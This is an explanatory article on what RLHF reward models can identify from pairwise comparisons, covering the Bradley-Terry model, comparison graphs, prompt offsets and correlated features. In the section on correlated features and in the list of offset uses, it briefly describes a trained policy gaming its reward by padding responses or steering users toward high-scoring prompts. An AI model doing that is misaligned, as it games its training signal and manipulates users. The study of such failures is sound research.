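# What Reward Models Can and Cannot Learn from a Limited Range of Compared Responses

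## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and identification

A reward model assigns a score to a response given a prompt. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The choices cover only a small part of what a language model could write, because the compared responses usually come from one or a few models answering in their ordinary way. Each choice also carries little information, since the annotator only picks one of two responses. Both facts limit what a reward model can learn, and some of these limits remain however many choices a developer collects. Economists have studied such limits, under the name of identification, since at least the 1930s.

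### How developers make and use preference data

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the usual procedure into three stages. In the first, the developer takes a language model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on prompts paired with good answers. The second stage produces the preference data and the reward model. For each prompt, the developer samples two responses and an annotator picks the better one. Annotators compare answers because that is much easier than writing an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer.

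In one record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The two answers differ in accuracy, length and caution, and nobody can tell from this one choice how much each difference affected the annotator's preference.

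Developers often build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into numerical features (4,096 in the smallest LLaMA model), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of these features.

In the third stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy. The objective is the average score of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable. Such regions exist partly because, in the standard procedure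 Rawat describes, annotators compare responses from the fine-tuned model, and training then moves the policy toward responses that model is less likely to write.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its origin in random utility

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

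P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, an advantage of 0.5 gives 62%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if a wins with probability p, the difference in reward is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so the developer can calculate how much better a is from how often it is chosen, provided the formula is right.

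Fitting a reward model means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression, and the input for each comparison is the features of one response minus those of the other. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary and can be set separately for each prompt.

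Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common shortcut that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It has the same problem. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that each labeled pair enters the DPO objective only through a difference in implicit reward, so comparisons cannot identify any change to the policy that leaves all those differences unchanged.

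Economists know the Bradley-Terry formula as the logit model with two options. McFadden (1972) gave it a foundation in economic theory in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and the scientific background to the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics explains the argument. Suppose a person's utility from each option is its reward, r(a) or r(b), plus a random term, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. Then a wins when b's random term minus a's is less than r(a) − r(b). If the two terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability that a wins is exactly the formula above. The general version multiplies the rewards by a constant, which is larger when the random terms vary less. The Bradley-Terry model sets that constant to 1, which means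 measuring reward in units of the noise.

The randomness in these models can be interpreted in two ways. Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959, the psychologists who first worked on such models, treated each individual's choice as random. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and used the random term to represent what the analyst does not know about that person, including their tastes. As he explains in ACCESS Magazine, tastes vary over a population, the attributes of the options set a tipping point in that distribution, and choice probabilities follow from the share of people on each side. A figure of 62% may therefore mean that each person picks a 62% of the time, or equally that 62% of people always pick a and the rest always pick b. An economist forecasting what share of commuters will take the bus can often leave the question open, but this is harder when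 the product is an assistant that answers people one at a time.

### An example: replies about grief

An artificial example, small enough to work out by hand, contains most of the difficulties. The prompt comes from someone who has recently lost a parent and asks how to get through the days. Replies differ in two features. Detail measures how much specific, practical advice a reply holds. Religiosity is 0 for a reply that never mentions God, prayer or an afterlife, and 1 for a reply that offers a prayer. The reward is

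reward = 0.5 × detail + b × religiosity.

People agree about detail but disagree about religion. Half the population has b = +2 and the other half has b = −2. One unit of religiosity raises a reply's value as much as four units of detail would for the first half, and lowers it by the same amount for the second half. If two replies are equally detailed but one has religiosity 1 and the other has religiosity 0, a person in the first half picks the religious reply 88% of the time and a person in the second half picks it 12% of the time.

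The developer knows none of this and samples replies from a language model that does not bring up religion unless the user does. Every sampled reply has religiosity 0, so the term with b drops out of every comparison. A reply with one more unit of detail wins 62% of the time, both among people with b = +2 and among people with b = −2. Every value of b, and every distribution of b over the population, therefore fits the data equally well.

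### Identification and estimation

Suppose the developer collects 100 comparisons in which one reply has exactly one more unit of detail than the other. The usual 95% confidence interval for the weight on detail runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is nearly useless. With 10,000 comparisons it runs from 0.46 to 0.54, and with a million from 0.496 to 0.504. This is an estimation problem, which the developer can solve by paying for more comparisons. More comparisons of this kind don't narrow the interval for b, which contains every real number even after a million.

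The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish between the errors that come from finite samples and the limits that hold "even from an infinite number of observations" (quoted in *A general theory of identification*, 2020). In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term, Lewbel (2018) gives a definition that applies directly here. A parameter is identified if, given the model, it is uniquely determined by everything that could be learned from unlimited data of the available type. Identification logically precedes estimation, because if a parameter is not identified, no estimator will converge to its true value as the data grow.

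Collecting ten times as many comparisons sampled from the same language model yields more data of the same type. Including religious replies among the compared responses, or labeling each choice with an identifier for the annotator who made it, changes the type of data. Either change can alter what is identified, even if the number of comparisons stays the same.

Lack of identification is easy to miss in practice because the fitting procedure still returns a number. In the grief example, changing b does not affect the fit, so the training algorithm leaves b at its starting value. If the developer adds a standard penalty on large weights, b goes to 0. A fitted weight of 0 looks just like a finding that people do not care about religion, although the comparisons contain no evidence about it either way.

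Unlimited data is an idealization in which annotators judge each pair so often that the exact choice probability becomes known. In real datasets, most pairs get a single label. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes using signals such as annotators' response times to measure the strength of preferences, notes that a model fitted to such labels without constraints could push differences in reward toward infinity. The smoothness of the neural network, which treats similar responses similarly, keeps the scores at sensible values. An analysis of identification therefore gives an upper limit on what a developer can learn, and a real dataset will usually fall short of it.

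### Support and partial identification

The support of the comparisons is the set of prompts and response pairs that have a positive probability of appearing in the data. In the grief example, it contains only pairs of secular replies. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define a comparison distribution, which records how often each pair appears for a given prompt, whichever response wins. They prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the mismatch between true and predicted choice probabilities, with weights taken from the comparison distribution. A pair that never appears has weight zero, so the model can be arbitrarily wrong about it without increasing the loss. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, minimizing the loss recovers the right choice probabilities for essentially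 every pair in the support, but the theorem gives no guarantee for other pairs.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can allow predictions outside the support. In the example, the reward is assumed to be linear in detail, so the developer can predict choices between secular replies far more detailed than any the annotators saw. If the linear form is wrong, the prediction is wrong too, and data from inside the support may not reveal the error. Lewbel's remark that identification always requires a model applies here, because the comparisons and the assumptions jointly determine the reward. But the linear form does not help identify b, because the two replies in a comparison never differed in religiosity.

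Parameters are partially identified when the data rule out some of their possible values but leave more than one. The two weights in the example are partially identified as a pair. Before seeing any data, the developer must allow every combination of a weight on detail and a weight on religiosity. Unlimited comparisons of secular replies leave only the combinations in which the weight on detail is 0.5, while b, the weight on religiosity, can still take any value. The developer could narrow the set further by assuming, say, that b lies between −3 and 3, but those limits would come from the assumption, and anyone who doubted it could reasonably ignore them.

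In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards are consistent with various kinds of data. They follow the econometricians Charles Manski and Elie Tamer in describing the whole set that the data and the stated assumptions allow, whereas many researchers add assumptions until only one reward remains. They prove that if people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons between all possible fragments of behavior determine the reward completely, except for events that can never happen. These comparisons must even include a single step against no step at all. A dataset sampled from one language model does not come close to this full support.

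According to the same paper, ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, a developer can rank secular replies to grieving users without knowing b, since every value of b gives the same ranking. But whether the assistant should offer a prayer depends on b, since b = +2 and b = −2 give opposite answers. Ambiguity is a particular risk in policy training, which can lead the policy to write replies unlike any that annotators compared.

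### Two ways for comparisons to fall short

In the grief example, the annotators had views on religious replies and would have expressed them, but the developer never learns those views because no annotator saw such a reply. This is a failure of support. The developer can fix it by obtaining different responses, either by sampling from other models, prompting for variety, or having people write them.

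Now suppose the developer does that, and half the comparisons set a religious reply against a secular one. Each annotator must still choose one of the two replies, and the labels are anonymous, so the developer cannot link one person's choices to each other. The vote totals may then be the same whether half the population prefers religious replies and half prefers secular ones, or everyone is indifferent to religion. The problem is the feedback format, since the annotators did compare the relevant responses. Adding more religious replies of the same kind does not help. The developer has to ask a different question, or at least record which answers came from the same person.

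Choices can conceal inattention as well as disagreement between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who sometimes don't pay attention to what they read and then give a default answer. For any reward function, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the observed choice frequencies exactly. Without further restrictions, neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model will separate the effects of reward, attention and defaults, even for pairs that annotators have judged thousands of times.

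## Checking which responses the comparisons connect

Anyone auditing a preference dataset can start by drawing its comparison graph, in which each response is a point and an edge joins two responses if annotators compared them. The simplest starting point is to treat the responses as separate items with no shared features, so that all the evidence about a response comes from comparisons. Statisticians have long ranked sports teams this way.

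### One unknown constant for each connected part

Suppose annotators compare reply A with reply B many times, and B with C many times, but never A with C. If A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, each difference in reward is 0.5. A's reward is therefore 1.0 higher than C's, so A should beat C 73% of the time. The same addition works for any two replies connected by a path of comparisons.

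If no path joins two replies, the votes contain no evidence about the difference in their rewards. Suppose the prompt about grief has six replies, with A1, A2 and A3 from one language model and B1, B2 and B3 from another. If the developer only pairs replies from the same model, adding 5 to the reward of every B reply changes none of the choice probabilities. The comparisons determine the rewards up to one constant for each connected part of the graph. A connected graph would determine all five independent differences in reward among the six replies, but this one determines only four.

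Fitting software usually removes the arbitrary zero point by making all the rewards sum to zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this makes the solution unique only if the graph is connected. If the graph has two separate parts, the developer can still raise one group of rewards and lower the other while keeping the sum at zero.

Even in a connected graph, the prediction that A beats C 73% of the time assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula holds for A and C, a pair that nobody compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove a guarantee for Bradley-Terry training, but it covers only A against B and B against C. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. The assumption is strong because six replies have 15 choice probabilities, and the model has only five free numbers to fit them. When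 Pukdee and colleagues trained on 131,072 synthetic comparisons that violated the formula, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the formula held.

### Ford's condition for a finite fit

A connected graph is enough to determine every difference in reward if the number of votes is unlimited, but the fit can still fail when votes are limited. If a reply wins every comparison it takes part in, raising its reward always makes the observed votes more probable, so its reward has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

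In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford proved that the maximum-likelihood fit is finite and unique if and only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group.

Now suppose annotators compare every pair of A replies and every pair of B replies 100 times each, but compare A1 with B1 only 4 times. Suppose also that all six replies are equally good, so each vote is a coin flip. The four bridging votes all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. If they do, Ford's condition fails and the estimated gap between the two groups is infinite, despite the 600 other comparisons. The differences within each group are unaffected. The only possible finite estimates of the gap are 0, if the bridging votes split evenly, and log 3 (about 1.1) in either direction, if they split three to one.

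Fang and colleagues describe two common remedies, a penalty on large rewards and a Bayesian prior. Both guarantee a finite estimate, but after a four-to-nil vote its size depends heavily on the developer's choice of prior. With a normal prior centered on zero for the gap between A1 and B1, the best estimate of the gap is 1.0 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 2.6 if it is 3.

Ordinary preference data almost never meet Ford's condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in a single pair. Each pair then has one vote and no connection to any other pair. Public leaderboards that rank whole language models have far more data per item. One cited in the paper had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model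 appeared in over 26,000 on average. Reward models compensate for the shortage by computing scores from features that responses share, so a vote on one pair is evidence about others.

### Measuring weak connections

A graph can be connected and still have a weak link, like the four votes between A1 and B1. Statisticians measure this with the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column for each response. The diagonal entry for a response is the number of comparisons it took part in. The entry for two different responses is minus the number of comparisons between them. The matrix has one eigenvalue of zero for each connected part of the graph, so its second-smallest eigenvalue, called the spectral gap, is positive only if the graph is connected. In the six-reply example, the spectral gap is 2.6. Spreading the same 604 comparisons evenly over all 15 pairs would raise it to about 242.

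The Laplacian also gives a measure for each pair. Imagine every comparison as a one-ohm resistor joining two responses. The effective resistance between responses i and j is what an electrician would measure between those two points:

R(i, j) = xᵀ L⁺ x,

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian and x is a vector with 1 for response i, −1 for response j and 0 for the rest. Many short routes between two responses make the resistance low. Between A1 and A2, current can flow directly through 100 parallel resistors (1/100 ohm) or by way of A3 (2/100 ohm), and the two routes together have a resistance of 1/150 ohm. Only four parallel resistors join A1 to B1, so the resistance there is 1/4 ohm.

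A vote that goes one way with probability p gives p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in reward. When rewards are equal, p is 1/2 and each vote gives 1/4 of a unit, so in large samples the variance of an estimated difference is 4 times the effective resistance.

| Pair | Effective resistance | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1/150 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| A1 and B1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.0 |

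A standard error of 1.0 is very large on this scale. If the estimated gap between A1 and B1 is 0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +2, so A1 could win anywhere from 12% to 88% of the time. Four votes are too few for the large-sample formula to be accurate, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Raising the comparisons within each group from 100 to 10,000 per pair would cut the standard error for differences within a group to 0.016, but the standard error for the gap between A1 and B1 would stay at 1.0. Spreading the original 604 comparisons evenly over all pairs would give a standard error of 0.18 for every difference.

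Until recently, theorems about such errors in large graphs mostly required every response to have a similar number of comparisons, or imposed conditions that are hard to check. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed those requirements. They prove that with n responses, the error in the estimated difference between i and j is at most a constant times

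√(R(i, j) × log n) + (log n)² / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the spectral gap. The bound holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − 1/n², once n is large enough. It assumes that the true rewards stay within a fixed range as n grows, and that the spectral gap grows faster than (log n)². The constant increases with the range of the rewards, because votes on lopsided pairs carry less information. At a difference of 2, a vote carries less than half as much as it does at a difference of 0.

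The first term depends on the particular pair. The second arises because the logistic curve is not a straight line, and it depends on the whole graph, so it can overstate the error for an individual pair. In the six-reply example, the weak bridge lowers the spectral gap, although the bridging votes do not affect the estimated difference between A1 and A2.

Han and colleagues also give an approximation that makes auditing easier. If the graph is well connected and annotators compare each pair at most once, the effective resistance between two responses is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the number of comparisons involving each response. If each response has 50 comparisons, the standard error of their estimated difference is therefore about 0.4.

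Effective resistance measures random error, but an unbalanced design can also add bias. In one case that Han and colleagues work out, annotators compare two reference responses with every other response but never with each other. Suppose they compare each of 10,000 other responses 100 times with each reference, and that one reference is log 2 better than those responses and the other is log 2 worse. By Han and colleagues' formula, the estimated difference between the references has a random error of about 0.003 and a bias of about 0.0075. Both are negligible for most purposes, but a 95% confidence interval that ignored the bias would usually miss the true value.

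### Connectivity and margin in preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues extend connectivity to reward models that share information between responses. For any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, they calculate the average squared disagreement between f and g about the differences in reward within the compared pairs. They divide this by the variance of f − g over the target responses, which are those the developer wants scored accurately. The variance is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio across all choices of f and g. If two reward functions agree on the difference in reward within every compared pair but rank the target responses differently, the connectivity degree is zero, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which function is right. When each response is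 a separate item, the measure reduces to the spectral gap of the comparison graph.

The second quantity in their analysis is the margin, the true difference in reward between two responses. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the difference is smaller than the margin. Their bound on accuracy combines the two:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

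for whichever threshold k gives the best result. D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Halving the connectivity doubles the second term, and the developer can offset this only by making the complexity term half as large, which takes more data or a simpler model.

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied whether the losing responses tended to be very bad or nearly as good as the winners. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing the losing responses to maximize connectivity helped when margins were large and made little difference when they were small.

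They then fitted linear reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
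| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, which may explain why they connect poorly to general instructions. The SHP model did better than the models for either of these datasets, despite its smaller margins. This fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence because they also differ in subject matter and labeling method. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. The measure seems more useful for flagging badly matched data than for ranking datasets.

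### Offsets between prompts

Developers normally ask annotators to compare responses to the same prompt. If each point in the graph is a prompt-response pair, the graph has at least one separate part for each prompt. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves at least 10,000 constants undetermined, one offset per prompt, no matter how many times annotators compare every pair of responses within each prompt.

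By Skalse and colleagues' test, the offsets are harmless if they cannot change the result of whatever the developer does with the scores.

Ordinary policy training passes this test. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β).

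Adding an offset C to the reward for every response to the prompt multiplies all these quantities by exp(C / β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for decisions that take several steps, policies of this general type do not change under potential shaping, which shifts the total reward for a complete sequence of actions by an amount that depends only on the starting state. A prompt's offset is a shift of this kind, with the prompt as the starting state. Offsets also cancel when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt, or compares two policies by their average scores on the same prompts.

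They do not cancel in several other common uses:

- **Thresholds.** If a developer blocks every response that scores below 0, a prompt with an offset of −3 may lose all its good responses, while a prompt with an offset of +3 keeps its bad ones.
- **Filtering.** Keeping the top tenth of all prompt-response pairs as training data selects partly for prompts with high offsets.
- **Averages over different prompts.** A higher average score on medical questions than on legal ones is no evidence that the medical answers are better.
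- **Conversations with several turns.** If the developer adds up the scores of successive replies, each reply affects what the user writes next, and training can steer users toward prompts with high offsets.

Offsets can change the ranking of responses to a single prompt if a developer combines several reward models. Suppose one model gives replies a and b scores of 2 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 1, and the developer cautiously uses the lower of the two scores for each reply. The replies tie at 0. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes a the winner, and adding 10 to both of the first model's scores makes b the winner. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore adds a penalty to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. This makes scores from different models more comparable, but the zero point is only a convention. Two excellent replies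 to one prompt and two terrible replies to another would both have scores that sum to nearly zero, so the scores are still unsuitable for quality thresholds.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before using reward scores for safety checks or routing requests between models. But a single calibration curve for all prompts cannot remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. Fitting the curve also requires some absolute judgments, such as whether a response is acceptable.

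Some evidence suggests that the problem occurs in practice. *WildReward* (2026) measured how often a reward model scored a good response above a bad one when the two could come from different conversations. Several models trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective did clearly worse than one trained on users' reactions converted to an absolute scale. The models also differed in their training data, so the test does not show how much of the gap came from offsets.

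Errors in the size of reward differences matter more in policy training than in picking the best of several responses. Picking the best only requires the right order, which Sun and colleagues argue is all a reward model needs to provide, but training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty also uses the sizes of the differences. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two replies and the penalty's weight β is 1, a reward difference of 1 leads to a policy that gives the better reply 73% of the time. A difference of 10 preserves the order but leads to a policy that gives the better reply more than 99.9% of the time.

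### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could in principle supply the missing links by judging whether a reply to one prompt is better than a reply to another. Sun and colleagues recommend such cross-prompt comparisons, mainly because they expect the labels to be more accurate. Two responses that one model gives to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. For normally distributed rewards within a prompt, they calculate that annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly at one variance and 84% at ten times that variance. Average quality also varies between prompts, so responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. They prove that cross-prompt comparisons improve average label accuracy under fairly general conditions.

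Their experiments used six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model provided 40,000 noisy labels for each run in place of human annotators. The researchers then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and scored that response with the golden model. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results than same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was large when both responses to a prompt came from the middle of the quality range, but mostly disappeared when the same-prompt pairs were the best and worst of ten responses. Randomly sampled pairs were about as close in reward as the mid-quality pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could be improved.

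These results are better evidence about the value of varied pairs than about people's ability to compare across prompts. A golden reward model gives every prompt-response pair a number, so it can always rank a condolence message against a piece of Python code. A person asked which is better may not know what the question means, and two people may interpret it differently. If the golden model was itself trained on same-prompt comparisons, the offsets between its scores for different prompts are arbitrary, and the simulated labels reproduce them.

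Even accurate labels can be uninformative. If annotators nearly always prefer an answer to an easy question over an answer to an impossible one, their votes provide little information about which of two answers to the easy question is better. Sun and colleagues conclude from another of their theorems that compared responses should be fairly close in reward, because estimates of large differences are unstable.

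Linking 10,000 prompts requires at least 9,999 cross-prompt comparisons, and with only that many, every link would depend on a single vote. If the developer picks the prompts to compare at random, standard results on random graphs imply that about 46,000 comparisons are needed before the graph is likely to be connected.

A cheaper option for some purposes is to include the same reference reply, such as a polite refusal, among the compared responses for every prompt. The developer can then set the refusal's reward to zero and measure how much better each response is than refusing. A threshold on that scale specifies how much better than a refusal a response must be, but the comparisons still don't show whether refusing one prompt is as good as refusing another.

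## Checking which features vary between compared responses

Preference datasets often consist of unconnected pairs, so reward models rely on features that many responses share. Sun and colleagues describe earlier versions of this idea. In 1973, Springall assumed that a competitor's ability was a linear combination of features, and in 1988, Bockenholt treated the Bradley-Terry model as a special logistic regression. If detail and religiosity are the only features that matter in the grief example, a developer who knows their two weights can score any reply, including one that nobody has compared.

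The drawback is that the developer must trust the list of features, because two replies with the same listed features get the same reward, whatever else differs between them. If annotators also like warmth, which isn't on the list, and detailed replies tend to be warm, the weight on detail will include some of the value of warmth, and the model will overrate replies that are detailed but cold. Even with a perfect list, the developer can learn from the comparisons only about features that differ within pairs.

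### The feature-difference matrix and its null space

Let φ(a) be the vector of a's features and w the vector of weights, so the reward is r(a) = w·φ(a). The log-odds that a beats b are then w·(φ(a) − φ(b)). Let X be the matrix of feature differences, with one row per comparison and one column per feature. The choice probabilities depend on the weights only through the product Xw. If v is in the null space of X, meaning Xv = 0, then w and w + v predict the same choice probabilities for every pair in the dataset.

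Unlimited votes on each pair would determine Xw, which determines w up to a vector in the null space of X. A prediction about a new pair is identified if and only if the pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the rows of X. The rank of X is the number of independent directions in which the comparisons determine the weights w.

In the grief example, three comparisons of secular replies might give the rows (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), where the first number is the difference in detail and the second the difference in religiosity. The rank is 1, and the null space consists of the multiples of (0, 1), which is the direction of b. The difference (3, 0) is a linear combination of these rows, but (0, 1) is not.

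Suppose the developer adds thousands of comparisons in which both replies offer a prayer. Even if half the replies in the dataset are then religious, every new row has a 0 in the second column, so b remains unidentified. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) calls the features that vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences". It gives nearly the same example, in which both responses in every pair are secular or both are traditional, so the dataset cannot measure a preference between the two.

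Features of the prompt alone, such as its topic, always cancel when both responses answer the same prompt, but combinations of prompt and response features do not, and they often matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. A model that allows for this needs a separate weight on conciseness for each type of task. If conciseness varies only among the summaries, the weight for creative writing is unidentified.

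Movva and colleagues may have found a case of this in Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which annotators held conversations about values. After controlling for length, they found that responses emphasizing sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The annotators were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% placed themselves on the political left or center. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts where it came up. These comparisons are poor evidence about prompts where sustainability is relevant, but a reward model with a single weight on sustainability would apply the same penalty to those prompts too.

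### Features that vary together

A matrix can have full rank and still leave some weights very uncertain. The Fisher information matrix measures this. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it for a linear Bradley-Terry model as

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i and pᵢ is the probability that the first response wins. In large samples, the inverse of I is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. If each response has a feature of its own and all rewards are equal, I is the graph Laplacian divided by four, so the effective resistance of the previous section is a special case. A vector in the null space of X is an eigenvector of I with eigenvalue zero. A small positive eigenvalue marks a direction in which the comparisons contain some information, but not much.

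Length and quality are the usual example of features that vary together, because better answers often take more words. Suppose the differences in length and quality within a pair each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is ρ, and in most pairs each response has close to a 50% chance of being chosen. The variance of each estimated weight is then 1 / (1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation.

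| Correlation | Variance multiplier | Standard error with 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.142 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

At a correlation of 0.95, the developer needs about ten times as many comparisons to get the same precision. The sum of the two weights is still easy to estimate, with a standard error of 0.02, because in most pairs one response is both longer and better. The difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.13.

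When quality and length have a correlation of 1 across the compared responses, the comparisons identify only the sum of their weights. Suppose annotators give quality a weight of 0.5 and don't care about length. Any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit equally well, and a small penalty on squared weights leads the model to give each feature 0.25. If a padded response is two units longer than a rival and one unit worse, annotators would choose it 38% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 56%. A policy trained on this model could raise its score by writing longer responses that are no better.

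Annotators do favor long answers in real datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring which traits preference data encourage, reports a strength of 0.34 for verbosity in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data. Positive numbers mean that annotators favored the trait. These figures do not show whether annotators preferred length itself or whatever longer answers contain. Movva and colleagues try to separate the two by including the difference in word count in their regressions, which works only to the extent that the other features vary among responses of similar length.

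Annotators can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by giving reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit the data perfectly using only color. The researchers ask annotators for a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the model to predict the choice from the part of its representation that matches the reason. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines under distribution shifts. This method changes the feedback format instead of the compared items, and it depends on people knowing why they chose. Movva and colleagues checked the written explanations in Community Alignment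 against the four features their method identified as most active in each pair. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much correlated features harm a neural reward model. They used UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in following instructions. They trained the reward model only on the text and on labels based on the true reward. One test set had the same correlation as the training set, and the other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the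 other followed instructions better.

| Training correlation | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without correlation, probably because the two features partly offset each other and leave a smaller difference in reward. The fairest measure of the damage from correlation is therefore the fall from 64.5% to 57.8% in the last column. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so ordinary data are already well into this range. If the feature differences are normally distributed, conflicting pairs make up half of an uncorrelated dataset, 28% at a correlation of 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. These are the pairs that show how annotators trade one feature against the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their scarcity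 is a statistical problem, not a failure of identification, since some conflicting pairs remain in every training set.

### Overlap between prompts, responses and objectives

The rank condition assumes that the reward is linear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to work out what a developer needs without that assumption. They treat each comparison as an experiment in which the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. The developer wants to know what the annotator would have chosen if the prompt or responses had been different.

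Three assumptions are enough. The recorded label must be the annotator's choice for the pair shown, no hidden factor may affect both what annotators see and what they prefer, and every prompt and pair of responses must have a positive probability of appearing. The third assumption cannot realistically hold for text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker ones. The first is that a set of latent features captures everything about the text that affects the reward. The second, which they call latent overlap, is that every combination of prompt features and response features has a positive probability. If annotators have different objectives, latent overlap must hold among the annotators with each objective.

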